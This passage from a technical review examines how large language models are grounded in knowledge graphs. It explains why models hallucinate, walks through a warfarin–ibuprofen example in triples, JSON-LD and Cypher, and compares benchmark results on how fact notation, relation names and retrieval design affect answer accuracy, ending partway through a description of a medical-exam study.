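# Grounding large language models in knowledge graphs for decision-making: evidence and limits

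## How facts from a knowledge graph reach a language model

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting which small piece of text is likely to come next. A knowledge graph stores facts as a network of entities linked by named relations. To ground a model in a knowledge graph, a developer takes facts from the graph and supplies them with the user's question, usually in the prompt. Developers hope the model will then invent less and make better decisions than it would with the question alone.

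A language model might be asked whether a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, can also take ibuprofen, a common painkiller. The usual answer is no, because ibuprofen is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), and NSAIDs raise the risk of bleeding in people on warfarin. The model might reach that answer from its parametric knowledge, which is what it can answer from training alone, or from facts included in its input.

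By 2023, there were already dozens of systems for supplying language models with facts from knowledge graphs, which Agrawal, Kumarage and colleagues (2023) surveyed in *Can Knowledge Graphs Reduce Hallucinations in LLMs?* One of them, KAPING, matched the entities in a question to a graph, fetched the facts around them and added those to the prompt, without retraining the model. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list five methods: put graph facts into the training text, build them into the model's architecture, fine-tune an existing model on them, retrieve them when a question arrives, or use them to correct the output afterwards. Retrieval is the easiest to keep current, because a changed fact needs only an edit to the graph. Its general form, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), searches a collection for relevant material and puts it in the prompt before the model answers.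 GraphRAG is the variant that searches a graph or uses one to organise the search.

### Why models hallucinate

A model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often parts of words. Jelodar, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Graphs, Large Language Models, and Agents*, give the probability of an output y, for a prompt C, as a product over its tokens:

P(y | C) = P(y₁ | C) × P(y₂ | C, y₁) × P(y₃ | C, y₁, y₂) × …

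The probability of each token depends on the prompt and the tokens already written. Training sets the model's parameters so that these probabilities match a very large body of text. This favors true statements only to the extent that the text is true. Grounding changes the context, C, but not the parameters. C cannot exceed the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once.

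Even error-free training text would not remove false statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove this by comparing writing with an easier job, sorting plausible statements into valid and invalid ones. If a model's own probabilities do the sorting, then

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of wrong ones, and δ is a calibration gap that training tends to keep small. Birthdays show what the bound means. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is close to zero, and no pattern links a name to a date. A model that has never met the date can only sort by chance, and the bound then says that nearly everything it writes on the matter is wrong. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should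 expect a newly trained model to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays.

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most tests give points only for right answers, so guessing raises its score. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two further explanations for hallucination. One is a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. The other is that training on human ratings favours agreeable answers because raters prefer them. Grounding can still help, because models struggle to recall facts that appeared once or never in training but can easily copy them from a prompt. However, supplying facts does not by itself reduce a model's tendency to guess when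 those facts don't contain the answer, and Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis also covers models that search and retrieve.

### False statements and unsupported ones

A hallucination is a statement that is false or that the material given to the model does not support. In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) call the first a matter of factuality and the second a matter of faithfulness, and note that an unsupported statement can still be true.

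Suppose the prompt contains only facts about warfarin, bleeding and drug classes. If the model adds that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach, its statement is true but unsupported by the prompt. Now suppose the graph wrongly lists ibuprofen as safe to take with warfarin. If the model repeats this from the prompt, its statement is supported but dangerously false. An experiment that scores only support will penalise the first statement and accept the second, while one that scores only truth will do the reverse. Much of the apparent disagreement between studies of grounding arises because they counted different errors.

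### The same facts in three notations

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple of subject, predicate and object, where the predicate names the relation. An ontology sets the definitions and rules for the kinds of entity and relation the graph may contain. A medical ontology might specify that only a patient can take something and only a drug can be taken, which lets software reject the triple (ibuprofen, takes, patient). *Semantic Reasoning in Medicine* (2026) similarly describes medical graphs as having a schema layer of general concepts and an instance layer of particular ones.

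Here are four facts for the warfarin case, first as sentences:

> Patient 17 takes warfarin. Ibuprofen is an NSAID. NSAIDs raise the risk of bleeding with warfarin. Warfarin treats venous thrombosis.

As a list of triples they become:

```
(Patient 17, takes, warfarin)
(ibuprofen, member of, NSAID)
(warfarin, bleeding risk raised by, NSAID)
(warfarin, treats, venous thrombosis)
```

No single triple records that ibuprofen is a problem for Patient 17. The reader has to go from the patient to warfarin, from warfarin to the class of NSAIDs, and from the class to ibuprofen. Each step along a relation is a hop, so this is a three-hop question. The answer path is the set of triples that must be followed to reach the correct answer, here the first three. The fourth triple is a distractor because it is true and about the right drug but doesn't help answer this question.

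JSON-LD is a web standard for writing linked facts in JSON, a common format for exchanging data, with identifiers that fix what each name refers to. The same four facts look like this:

```
{
  "@context": {
    "ex": "urn:example:",
    "label": "ex:label",
    "takes": "ex:takes",
    "memberOf": "ex:memberOf",
    "bleedingRiskRaisedBy": "ex:bleedingRiskRaisedBy",
    "treats": "ex:treats"
  },
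  "@graph": [
    { "@id": "ex:patient17", "label": "Patient 17",
      "takes": { "@id": "ex:warfarin" } },
    { "@id": "ex:ibuprofen", "label": "ibuprofen",
      "memberOf": { "@id": "ex:nsaid" } },
    { "@id": "ex:warfarin", "label": "warfarin",
      "bleedingRiskRaisedBy": { "@id": "ex:nsaid" },
      "treats": { "@id": "ex:thrombosis" } },
    { "@id": "ex:nsaid", "label": "NSAID" },
    { "@id": "ex:thrombosis", "label": "venous thrombosis" }
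  ]
}
```

The `@context` block is a glossary that maps each short word used below it to a full identifier. The standard itself, *JSON-LD 1.1* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2020), compares it to the shared surroundings that let two people talk in shorthand. Its first entry makes `ex` an abbreviation for `urn:example:`, so `ex:takes` is short for `urn:example:takes`. The next lines define the words for the readable name and the four relations. A hospital's `takes` (a medicine) and a university's `takes` (an exam) would have different identifiers, so a program that merged the two databases would keep them apart.

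The facts are listed under `@graph`, with one entry for each entity. The `@id` in each entry gives the entity's identifier, and `label` gives a name that a person can read. Curly brackets that contain only an `@id` point to an entity with its own entry elsewhere. The brackets after `takes`, for example, connect the patient's line to the warfarin line. Labels are triples too, so five of the document's nine triples only give names.

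These guarantees hold for software that follows the standard. A JSON-LD processor expands every short word into its identifier, ignores any key that the context does not define, and treats lists as unordered unless they are marked as ordered. A language model given the document in its prompt does none of this automatically. It receives the document as text and has to infer its meaning from the words it can recognise.

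So readable names matter more to a language model than to a database. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, wrote the same facts from Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph, in seven notations. In the JSON-LD version, the entities had labels but the relations appeared only as codes, such as `P17` for "country". The equivalent in the warfarin document would be to replace `bleedingRiskRaisedBy` with a number, which would remove the only phrase that indicates the danger. JSON-LD also uses more tokens, an average of 1,642 for fifty of Canedo's triples, compared with 644 for prose.

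### From question to answer

The system first has to match the entities mentioned in a text to entities in the graph. If a clinical note says "Coumadin", a brand name for warfarin, the system has to connect that word to the right node. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, show how much this step matters. They had GPT-4.1 write queries to a medical graph for exam questions. When the model made up its own entity names, none of the queries returned anything. After the researchers added a search that matches names by similarity of meaning and a few examples showing the direction of relations, 82% of the queries returned results.

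Next the system selects which triples to use, because it cannot take them all. PrimeKG, the public medical graph in that study, has over 100,000 entities and about 8 million links, according to *MedLVR* (2026). *MedLVR*'s own pipeline keeps at most 15 triples per entity and prefers direct relations with high confidence scores. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru also had to set a limit, because fetching every neighbour of the best-connected entities produced millions of rows. Such limits are practical, but they can exclude relevant facts. If the triple about NSAIDs ranks sixteenth for warfarin, it never reaches a model limited to 15. Canedo avoided the problem by building each set of facts from a known correct query, so the study provides a good deal of evidence about what happens after selection but does not directly test how well a real retriever selects.

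The chosen triples must then be serialised, meaning written out as text that the model can read. Wang and colleagues stress that the facts in a graph have no order, so serialisation has to impose one. Canedo tried five orders: grouped by subject, answer path first, outward from the entity in the question, alphabetical and random. Some notations partly override the chosen order. JSON-LD gathers everything about one subject into one entry, whereas prose keeps the order it is given.

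The next part of the prompt is the grounding instruction, which restricts the model to the supplied facts. Canedo's strict prompt contains the words "using only the provided facts" and requires an answer line followed by the triples that the model used. The permissive prompt instructs the model to use the information "along with your own knowledge" and sets no format. If the triple that identifies ibuprofen as an NSAID is deleted, the right response under the strict prompt is that the facts do not settle the question. A model given the permissive prompt can fill the gap from its training and correctly answer no, but the reader cannot tell from that answer where it came from.

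The model now generates its answer token by token, using the formula given earlier. The facts and the instruction are part of C, and they make some continuations more likely without guaranteeing any of them. *Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Hallucinations* (Lavrinovics, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) lists this lack of control among the main weaknesses of prompting, along with sensitivity to phrasing and possible conflicts between the evidence and what the model learned in training.

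The last step is checking the answer, which many systems skip. A program can compare each triple the model cites with the triples in the prompt. More elaborate methods, which Wang and colleagues review, extract the claims from a draft answer, look each one up in a trusted graph and have the model revise the draft. Lavrinovics and colleagues are sceptical of long chains of such steps, because a language model often performs all of them and can err at any one. The graph may need checking too. When a model builds the graph from documents, *GraphRAGProv* (2026) has it quote the passage that supports each triple, and sends back any quotation that a search of the source doesn't find.

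### Pasting facts in, or querying the graph

In the steps above a program picks the facts and the model reads them. The alternative is to give the model the graph as a tool. The model writes a query in a formal language, a database runs it, and the result goes back to the model. For the warfarin case a query in Cypher, one of the common graph languages, could be:

```
MATCH (p {label: 'Patient 17'})-[:TAKES]->(drug)
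      -[:BLEEDING_RISK_RAISED_BY]->(class)
      <-[:MEMBER_OF]-(new {label: 'ibuprofen'})
RETURN drug, class
```

The query matches any drug the patient takes whose bleeding risk rises when taken with a class of drugs that includes ibuprofen. The database follows the three hops exactly and returns warfarin and NSAID.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru compared both designs. The simple one searched for entities similar to the question, took the facts one hop away and added them to the prompt as triples. In the other, GPT-4.1 acted as an agent that linked the entities, wrote a multi-hop Cypher query, ran it, and had up to two rounds to correct a query that failed or returned nothing. GPT-4.1 wrote the queries whichever model gave the final answer, which separated skill at querying from skill at answering. Another arm used no language model, only a hand-written lookup that matched the database's reply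 to one of the answer options. This is a useful baseline because if a lookup can settle a question, the model only has to understand the request and put the reply into words.

Facts pasted into a prompt may omit the chain of facts that leads to the answer or bury it among distractors. Querying the graph returns little that is irrelevant, but the model can name the wrong entity or reverse a relation. An empty result is also ambiguous, because a prescriber cannot tell from it whether no dangerous interaction exists or nobody has entered it. *Large Language Models Meet Knowledge Graphs for Question Answering* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts systems by whether the graph serves as background, as a guide to reasoning or as a check on answers. It likewise finds that reasoning over a graph depends on how complete the graph is, and adds that traversing a large one is slow.

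### What makes a task a decision task

A decision task is one whose output is a choice among options, such as whether to approve a prescription. Which drugs raise the bleeding risk of warfarin is a factual question, and the answer is only one input to deciding whether a particular patient should have ibuprofen. The prescriber also needs to know how bad the pain is, whether the patient has bled before, what other painkillers are available, and how much worse a bleed would be than a few days of discomfort. A graph could contain some of this information, but mostly not how to weigh one harm against another, and two doctors who agree on every fact in the graph may still choose differently.

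*Linking Knowledge to Care* (2026) criticizes MedQA, the set of medical licensing questions that Mandarapu and Kunkunuru used, for giving the patient's whole situation at the start. Real decisions begin with limited information, and sometimes the best action is to ask a question first. A high MedQA score is therefore weak evidence that a model would notice that nobody had asked what other medicines the patient takes.

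Fixed options also change the kinds of error a model can make. Alansari and Luqman observe that models hallucinate less often when they have to pick from a short list than when they write freely, but the choice can still be unsound. A model limited to "approve" and "refuse" cannot invent a third drug, but it can wrongly approve the ibuprofen, or refuse it for a reason found in neither the graph nor the medical literature.

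### Three claims and their measures

Jelodar and colleagues say that explicit relational structure supports "reliable, interpretable, and generalizable reasoning". They argue from how the systems are built, so experiments are still needed to test whether the benefits appear. The argument for structured context consists of claims about factual consistency, interpretability and robustness.

Factual consistency means that answers agree with the facts. For short answers the usual measure is F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how much of an answer is right (precision, P) with how much of the right answer it contains (recall, R):

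F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Canedo computes F1 on tokens. If the correct answer is "venous thrombosis" and the model writes "deep venous thrombosis", two of its three words match, so precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. F1 works well for names and lists but badly for decisions. If the correct answer is "no", the reply "no, not with warfarin" scores only 0.4, because three of its four words are extra. Studies of decisions therefore tend to report accuracy, the share of cases in which the model chose the correct option.

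Grounding a model in a knowledge graph is said to make its answers interpretable because a person can trace them back to particular facts. Lavrinovics and colleagues say this holds only if the triples are correct and the model uses them. The closest common measure is evidence faithfulness, the share of the facts a model cites that were in the material it was given. If a model refuses the ibuprofen and cites three triples, one of which, "warfarin interacts with ibuprofen", was not in the prompt, it scores 2/3, even though the extra triple is true. Canedo scores faithfulness separately from the answer because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. A correct answer with invented citations suggests that the model remembered the answer and made up the support, while a wrong answer with genuine citations suggests that it found the facts but failed to combine them. Even a perfect score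 shows only that the cited facts were in the prompt, not that the model used them to produce the answer.

An answer is robust if it changes when something relevant changes and stays the same when only irrelevant things do. Researchers test this by rewording the question, reordering the triples, adding distractors or swapping in wrong facts, and measuring how far the score falls. When the output is a decision, they can count how often it changes. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) measures how much emotional pressure from the story around a case shifts a model's decisions. Across eight models, the shift was 0.5 percentage points when the model had to reply in a fixed JSON format and 0.8 when it replied in free text, neither distinguishable from zero. However, that comparison varied the format of the replies, not of the facts given to the model. Stable decisions can also be bad ones. For example,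 a model that approves ibuprofen for every patient on warfarin, however the request is worded, would pass a rewording test.

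## Experiments that change only the notation

The most direct way to compare JSON-LD with free text is to give a model the same facts and the same question in both. If nothing else changes, any difference between the answers comes from the notation. In practice, changing the notation can also replace names with codes, split one fact over several entries or make the prompt five times longer, and any of these could affect the score.

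### Countries in five notations

*KG-LLM-Bench* (Markowitz, Galiya and colleagues, 2025) compared five notations using Wikidata facts about past and present countries. Each question came with a subgraph of 200 triples and an instruction to use only those triples. The simplest notation, called a list of edges, was a plain list of triples. Structured JSON and structured YAML, which uses indentation instead of brackets, grouped the facts by subject and kept the ordinary names. JSON-LD and Turtle, both web standards, used identifiers for entities and relations and gave the names separately.

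The five tasks had 100 questions each. The easiest was to identify whether the graph contained a given triple. Half the triples were genuine and half had one part replaced, so guessing would score 0.5. Two other tasks were to count an entity's links of one type (the diplomatic relations of Uruguay, for example) and to count its neighbours with a certain property, which takes two hops. The last two were to find the entity with the most links and to find the shortest path between two entities. An answer scored 1 if it exactly matched a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

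The seven models all date from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google, GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.2 1B from Meta, and Nova Pro and Nova Lite from Amazon. Their average scores were:

| Notation | Mean tokens in prompt | Is the fact there? | Count links | Count neighbours | Most links | Shortest path | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
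| Structured JSON | 4,505 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| List of edges | 2,645 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Structured YAML | 2,903 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| Turtle | 8,171 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| JSON-LD | 13,503 | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.34 |

JSON-LD came last overall and used about five times as many tokens as the list. Even on the easiest task, the models misjudged 21% of the triples in JSON-LD and 7% in the list. In the warfarin case, one such error would be misjudging whether the graph lists ibuprofen as an NSAID, even though the prompt contains the answer.

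Brackets alone can't explain the gap, because structured JSON has them too and scored highest. A single fact from the benchmark shows a more important difference. The JSON-LD here leaves out the lines that give each entity's type:

```
List of edges:
(Andhra Pradesh, language used, Telugu)

Structured JSON:
"Andhra Pradesh": { "language used": ["Telugu"] }

JSON-LD:
{ "@id": "ex:R1", "label": "language used" }
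{ "@id": "ex:1", "label": "Andhra Pradesh",
  "ex:R1": [ { "@id": "ex:101" } ] }
{ "@id": "ex:101", "label": "Telugu" }
```

In the list and in structured JSON, the fact is in one place. In JSON-LD the model has to look up `ex:R1` and `ex:101` in other entries, which may be thousands of tokens away. Markowitz and colleagues suggest that both the identifiers and the extra length make the format harder to read. Their experiment can't separate the two effects, because the notations with identifiers are also the longest.

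Counting errors contributed a good deal to the low averages. The models were right more than 80% of the time when the correct count of links was one, but their accuracy fell to around 10% when it was more than four. Grouping helps because a model can count a country's languages more easily when they are listed together. This advantage matters less for a system that can count with a database query.

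The sample prompts in the paper's appendix also mislabel two notations, describing the list as JSON and the structured JSON as a list. This may be only a printing error. If the experiment used those prompts, the two best notations did well despite the misleading descriptions, and their lead over JSON-LD may be understated.

### Invented names, and the best notation for each model

To check whether the models were answering from memory, Markowitz and colleagues repeated every test with invented country names. The overall average barely changed, from 0.385 to 0.383. This is only limited evidence that the models weren't relying on memory, because memory could hardly have helped. For example, knowing how many countries border France is no use when the subgraph contains only some of those borders. When the task was to find the entity with the most links, invented names raised the average from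 0.12 to 0.16, perhaps because the models guessed more when the names were familiar. Still, the test makes it unlikely that familiarity with the countries explains the differences between notations.

The best notation varied from model to model. The scores below average the runs with real and invented names:

| Model | Best notation | Score with it | Score with JSON-LD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Turtle | 0.515 | 0.471 |
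| Gemini 1.5 Flash | List of edges | 0.382 | 0.362 |
| GPT-4o mini | List of edges | 0.449 | 0.280 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | List of edges | 0.259 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Structured JSON | 0.468 | 0.294 |
| Nova Lite | Structured JSON | 0.423 | 0.324 |
| Nova Pro | JSON-LD | 0.463 | 0.463 |

Nova Pro was the only model that did best with JSON-LD, and JSON-LD's lead over Turtle and the list, which both scored 0.456, was tiny. With real names alone, structured JSON was slightly ahead. JSON-LD ranked first because of the shortest-path task, where Nova Pro scored 0.42 with it and 0.17 with structured JSON. Across the other four tasks, Nova Pro averaged 0.48 with JSON-LD and 0.55 with structured JSON.

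The path result may hold for more than one model. Llama 3.3 70B scored almost nothing on paths in any notation, partly because it wrote out its reasoning instead of following the required format. When the researchers relaxed the scoring, it too did very well with JSON-LD and Turtle. They suspect a more fundamental reason but don't identify one. This exception matters because the warfarin question requires following a chain of links. However, a path in this task could run along any relation in either direction, whereas a prescriber needs a particular chain.

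### Factual questions in seven notations

Canedo used newer models and more ordinary questions. All 125 questions had answers in Wikidata. The 82 that need one or two hops came from LC-QuAD 2.0, a public collection, and the 43 that need three or more from another, QALD-10. For each question, Canedo built a subgraph of 50 triples from the answer path and genuine facts about nearby entities. The answer path made up 23 of the triples on average.

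The experiment tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All are older than the strongest models of December 2026. Each model answered every question in all seven notations under the strict prompt, for 5,250 answers in total. The score was F1, which gives partial credit for a partly correct list of names.

The seven notations included prose, a table with vertical bars between the columns, and Cypher, a query language used here to state facts. The other four were Turtle, JSON-LD, N-Triples and RDF/XML, which are standard ways of writing RDF, the web's common data model for triples. N-Triples writes every triple out in full, and RDF/XML uses tags like those of a web page.

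Prose, the table, Turtle, N-Triples and Cypher all scored between 0.580 and 0.589, while JSON-LD scored 0.503 and RDF/XML 0.495. Length doesn't explain the gap. N-Triples was the longest notation, at 2,383 tokens for fifty triples, but was among the best. RDF/XML, at 1,508 tokens, was shorter than JSON-LD but scored slightly lower. This counts against the idea that JSON-LD did badly in Markowitz and colleagues' benchmark simply because it was long, although their prompts were several times longer than the ones here.

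Nearly all the difference between notations was on the easiest questions, those with one hop, where the gap between the best and worst was 0.234. At three hops, the gap was 0.036. Some of the gap between the best and worst of seven groups is chance, so it overstates what a developer would gain by switching.

Canedo also changed just the order of the triples. In 3,000 trials, placing the answer path first instead of shuffling the triples changed F1 by only 0.006. In the prose format alone, the difference was −0.003.

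Canedo's "prose" comes from a program that joins the three parts of a triple and adds a full stop, which produces "Sungkyunkwan University country South Korea." Although the experiment is therefore good evidence of how JSON-LD compares with bare statements, it is weak evidence of how JSON-LD compares with sentences a person would write.

### The missing relation names

The two notations that did badly, JSON-LD and RDF/XML, were also the only two that Canedo lists as giving relations by their codes alone. Here is a fact from the JSON-LD version, without the entities' identifiers, followed by the same fact with the relation named:

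```
{ "rdfs:label": "Sungkyunkwan University",
  "wdt:P17": { "rdfs:label": "South Korea" } }

{ "rdfs:label": "Sungkyunkwan University",
  "country": { "rdfs:label": "South Korea" } }
```

Anyone could guess that `P17` means "country", because the fact links a university to South Korea. Other codes are harder to guess. The same university is linked to Seoul by `P131`, which means that it lies in that administrative area, and to Suwon by `P276`, which means that it has a location there. A model that doesn't know the codes can't tell which city answers which question. It may have learned the common Wikidata codes in training, since they are public, but it could not have learned the codes in a hospital's private graph.

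This would explain why the gap was largest at one hop. A one-hop question depends on finding the right relation, and without a readable relation name, a model has to guess. Among the five notations with names, the one-hop gap was only 0.021.

The explanation is plausible but unproven, because every notation with names also had a different syntax from the two without them. Canedo describes an experiment that would separate the two causes but did not run it. It would vary syntax and names independently, in a two-by-two design. Two of its four cells already have scores:

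| | Relations have names | Relations have only codes |
|---|---|---|
| Prose and Cypher | 0.58 to 0.59 | not run |
| JSON-LD and RDF/XML | not run | 0.50 |

If names are the cause, JSON-LD with names should rise to about 0.58, and prose with codes should fall to about 0.50. If syntax is the cause, adding or removing names should make little difference. Results in between would mean both matter.

The structured JSON in Markowitz and colleagues' benchmark nearly fills one of the table's empty cells. It puts readable names inside JSON's brackets, and it scored as well as a plain list. Their JSON-LD also had names but kept them in separate entries, and it still did badly. Together, the two studies suggest that a model needs a relation's name at the point where the fact appears, and that the brackets around it do little harm. Adding a third column to the table, for names kept in a separate entry,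 would test this directly.

In Canedo's paper, the caption of the sample notations counts Turtle among those with relation names, but the Turtle sample shows only codes such as `P17`, with a comment naming the object. If the models saw Turtle in that form, it reached the highest score, 0.589, without relation names. RDF/XML contained the same words and scored 0.495, so names could not explain the difference. The sample may be misprinted, though. In the N-Triples sample, a comment above each coded triple repeats it in readable words. Export software does not usually write such comments, so a developer who switched to standard N-Triples might not get the same result.

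In JSON-LD, adding a name takes only one line in the `@context`, such as `"country": "wdt:P17"`. Canedo recommends adding names and finds no support for changing the syntax.

### Sentences against triples

Neither study includes fluent sentences. Studies that do have compared them with plain triples, not with JSON-LD, so the comparison that matters most here, between fluent sentences and JSON-LD, has to be inferred from separate studies.

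Dai, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought*, compared triples from Wikidata subgraphs with text versions of the same subgraphs, produced either by fixed rules or by a second language model. ChatGPT, Vicuna 7B and Vicuna 13B all answered more questions correctly from a shuffled list of triples than from the text.

The conversion might have garbled some facts, so the researchers then started from human-written text, using Wikipedia articles and biomedical abstracts in which annotators had already marked the facts as triples. They also added GPT-4 and a Llama 3 model. On the Wikipedia articles, GPT-4 answered 59% of one-hop questions correctly from the text and 75% from the triples. At three hops, the figures were 18% and 25%. All five models did better with triples on both collections and at every number of hops.

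However, this second experiment changed more than the notation. An article contains many statements that no triple records, and it may refer to its subject as "she" or "the company". In producing the triples, the annotators had already left out the extra statements and worked out what such words referred to. Dai and colleagues also built their questions from the triples, so the wording of the questions and answers was closer to the triples than to the text. Their results show that extracting the relevant facts in advance helps a model, but not that a triple works better than a sentence stating the same fact.

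Turning triples into sentences can also introduce errors. *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (2023), which introduced KAPING, compared simple triples with free-form text from a trained converter. The system found relevant facts more successfully when they were in triple form. The paper suggests this was because the converter sometimes changed a triple's meaning.

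*OMNIA* (Ieng, Sahri and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a language model changes a fact's meaning when it rewrites a triple as a sentence. The system proposes facts that may be missing from a graph, and a small model, Mistral-7B, accepts or rejects each one after seeing it either as a triple or as a rewritten sentence. This yes-or-no judgement is the closest to a decision task among the notation experiments. When the instruction was simply to turn the triple into a sentence, the rewriting changed the meaning of 38 out of 500 facts, or about 8%, often by making a false statement sound true. When the instruction was to convert the triple as it stood, whether valid or not, all 500 kept their meaning.

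The researchers expected sentences to do better, because language models learn mostly from ordinary text. The results depended on the graph. When the prompt also included similar facts from the graph, the F1 scores were:

| Graph | Sentences | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| CoDEx-M (from Wikidata) | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| FB15k-237 (from Freebase, a former public graph) | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| WN18RR (from WordNet, a database of word meanings) | 0.72 | 0.87 |
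| Socio-Economic (private) | 0.68 | 0.58 |

F1 here combines the share of accepted facts that were true with the share of true facts that the model accepted. Half the test facts were true, so a model that accepted everything would score 0.67. On the private graph, sentences scored higher than triples, but still only about 0.67. Without related facts in the prompt, scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.75 across the four graphs, so most of those judgements were of little use, whether the facts were written as sentences or triples.

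Sentences did badly on WN18RR because its entities have names like `theophrastaceae.n.01`. Mistral-7B correctly rejected a triple that made pistachio a member of that plant family, but accepted the same claim when given the sentence "A member of the Theophrastaceae is a pistachio tree". The fluent wording may have made a false statement more convincing. If so, sentences are a risk in a system that has to reject false facts, and measuring accuracy only on true facts would not reveal it. Judging 500 facts without context also took longer with sentences, at about 1,518 seconds, than with triples, at 1,014.

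Prose uses somewhat more tokens than bare statements. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) presented the same facts about a set of entities as plain lines, as prose and as a table. The prose took 22% more tokens than the plain lines, and the table took 37% more. Canedo's JSON-LD took about 155% more tokens than the bare statements, so prose would probably still be much shorter than JSON-LD.

### Notation for the schema

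A model that queries a graph needs information about the kinds of entity and relation it contains, and the way a prompt describes them could affect the model's accuracy. *Natural Language Knowledge Graph Query Execution* (2026) reports results on 21 questions about brain-imaging records. The system answered all 21 correctly when given an ontology written in OWL, the web standard for ontologies, but only nine when given a SQL database schema that software had generated from the same ontology. Copying the ontology's explanatory notes into the SQL as comments raised the score to 12.

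The notes account for some of the difference, which again suggests that readable descriptions help. But the comparison was uneven because the researchers had designed the ontology, but not the SQL version, specifically for questions in ordinary language. Querying an SQL database also normally requires a different query language.

*Enhancing Manufacturing Knowledge Access with LLMs and Context-aware Prompting* (Monka, Grangel-González and colleagues, 2025), a study at the engineering company Bosch, found no such clear pattern. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 parts of two manufacturing ontologies, either in Turtle or as tables. The model wrote queries for 17 questions, and the researchers measured the share of terms in each query that existed in the ontology. With the simplest prompt, Turtle scored 0.95 and the table 0.83 in one test on the first ontology. In a test on the second, which included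 fuller definitions, Turtle scored 0.63 and the table 0.90.

The tables left out some of the links between classes and properties, so the content changed as well as the notation. The measure is also lenient, because a query can use only real terms and still retrieve the wrong information. Choosing the relevant part of the ontology had a more consistent effect than changing the notation. With the simplest prompt and a table, it raised the score on the first ontology from 0.59 to 0.83.

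### Model strength, task and question depth

Notation seems to affect stronger models less. In Canedo's experiment, the gap between the best and worst notations was 0.160 for the three cheaper models and 0.062 for the three stronger ones. The older benchmark shows the same pattern on its easiest task, which was to tell whether a fact was in the graph. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 100% of the time with the list and 98% with JSON-LD, while GPT-4o mini fell from 98% to 67%.

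*Lost in Serialization* (2025) found a similar pattern on abstract graph problems, where the points and links have no real-world meaning. The experiment rewrote the same links as JSON and in two styles of program code. Qwen-7B, a small open model, did best with JSON but was still right only 34% of the time. OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120B reached 88% in every notation except one of the code styles. The G1 models, which had been fine-tuned on graph problems in the original text format, generally did best with that format. These results suggest that the gaps between notations may be smaller still for the models of late 2026, but none of these studies tested one.

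The ranking of notations can also reverse from one task to another. Structured JSON helped with counting, the plain list helped with finding the entity with the most links, and JSON-LD and Turtle helped some models find paths. None of these tests measures the main advantage of a formal notation, which is that software can check it. In one task from *LLM-KG-Bench 3.0* (Meyer, Frey and colleagues, 2025), the model has to repair a document with syntax errors in Turtle, N-Triples or JSON-LD. A program reads the result and returns any remaining error to the model, for up to three rounds. Software can't check free text in this way, so a formal notation may still be better when the model writes facts back to the graph.

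The effect of question depth is harder to interpret because Canedo's one- and two-hop questions all came from LC-QuAD and the deeper ones all came from QALD. Notation seems to stop mattering once a question needs several hops, but differences between the two collections could also explain this. QALD questions had more correct answers each, 7.7 on average compared with 3.1. The full answer was present in 76 of the 82 LC-QuAD subgraphs but in only 16 of the 43 from QALD. If the answer is missing from the prompt, no notation can help a model find it, and scores will be similarly low for all notations.

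The counting tasks in Markowitz and colleagues' benchmark avoid that problem, because every question came from the same graph and had its answer in the prompt. On these tasks the gap widened with depth, with structured JSON beating JSON-LD by about 0.11 when the model counted an entity's own links and by 0.21 when it also had to look at the links of the entity's neighbours. The benchmark used older models and a different kind of question, so its result doesn't refute Canedo's. To settle the matter, a researcher would need questions of every depth from the same source, with the answer present in every subgraph.

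## Experiments that add or remove the facts

A graph is worth connecting to a model only if the model answers better with it than without it. To test this, researchers ask the model the same questions with and without the graph's facts in the prompt. The result depends on whether the model had already learned those facts and on the prompt's instructions for answering when no facts are supplied.

### Exam questions and a public medical graph

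Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, found that general-purpose models did better than specialised clinical assistants. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru then asked whether a knowledge graph would help such models further. Their study has six arms, or conditions, though no single experiment used them all:

| Arm | How the facts reach the answer |
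|---|---|
| No retrieval | The model has only the question |
| Pasted triples | A program finds entities similar to the question and pastes the facts one hop away into the prompt |
| Agent-written queries | GPT-4.1 writes a query, and the answering model reads what the database returns |
| Lookup without a model | A hand-written program queries the graph and matches the result to an answer option |
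| Source text | The relevant passage goes into the prompt, with no graph |
| Text to graph | A model copies each fact from the passage into the graph once, and a lookup answers later questions |

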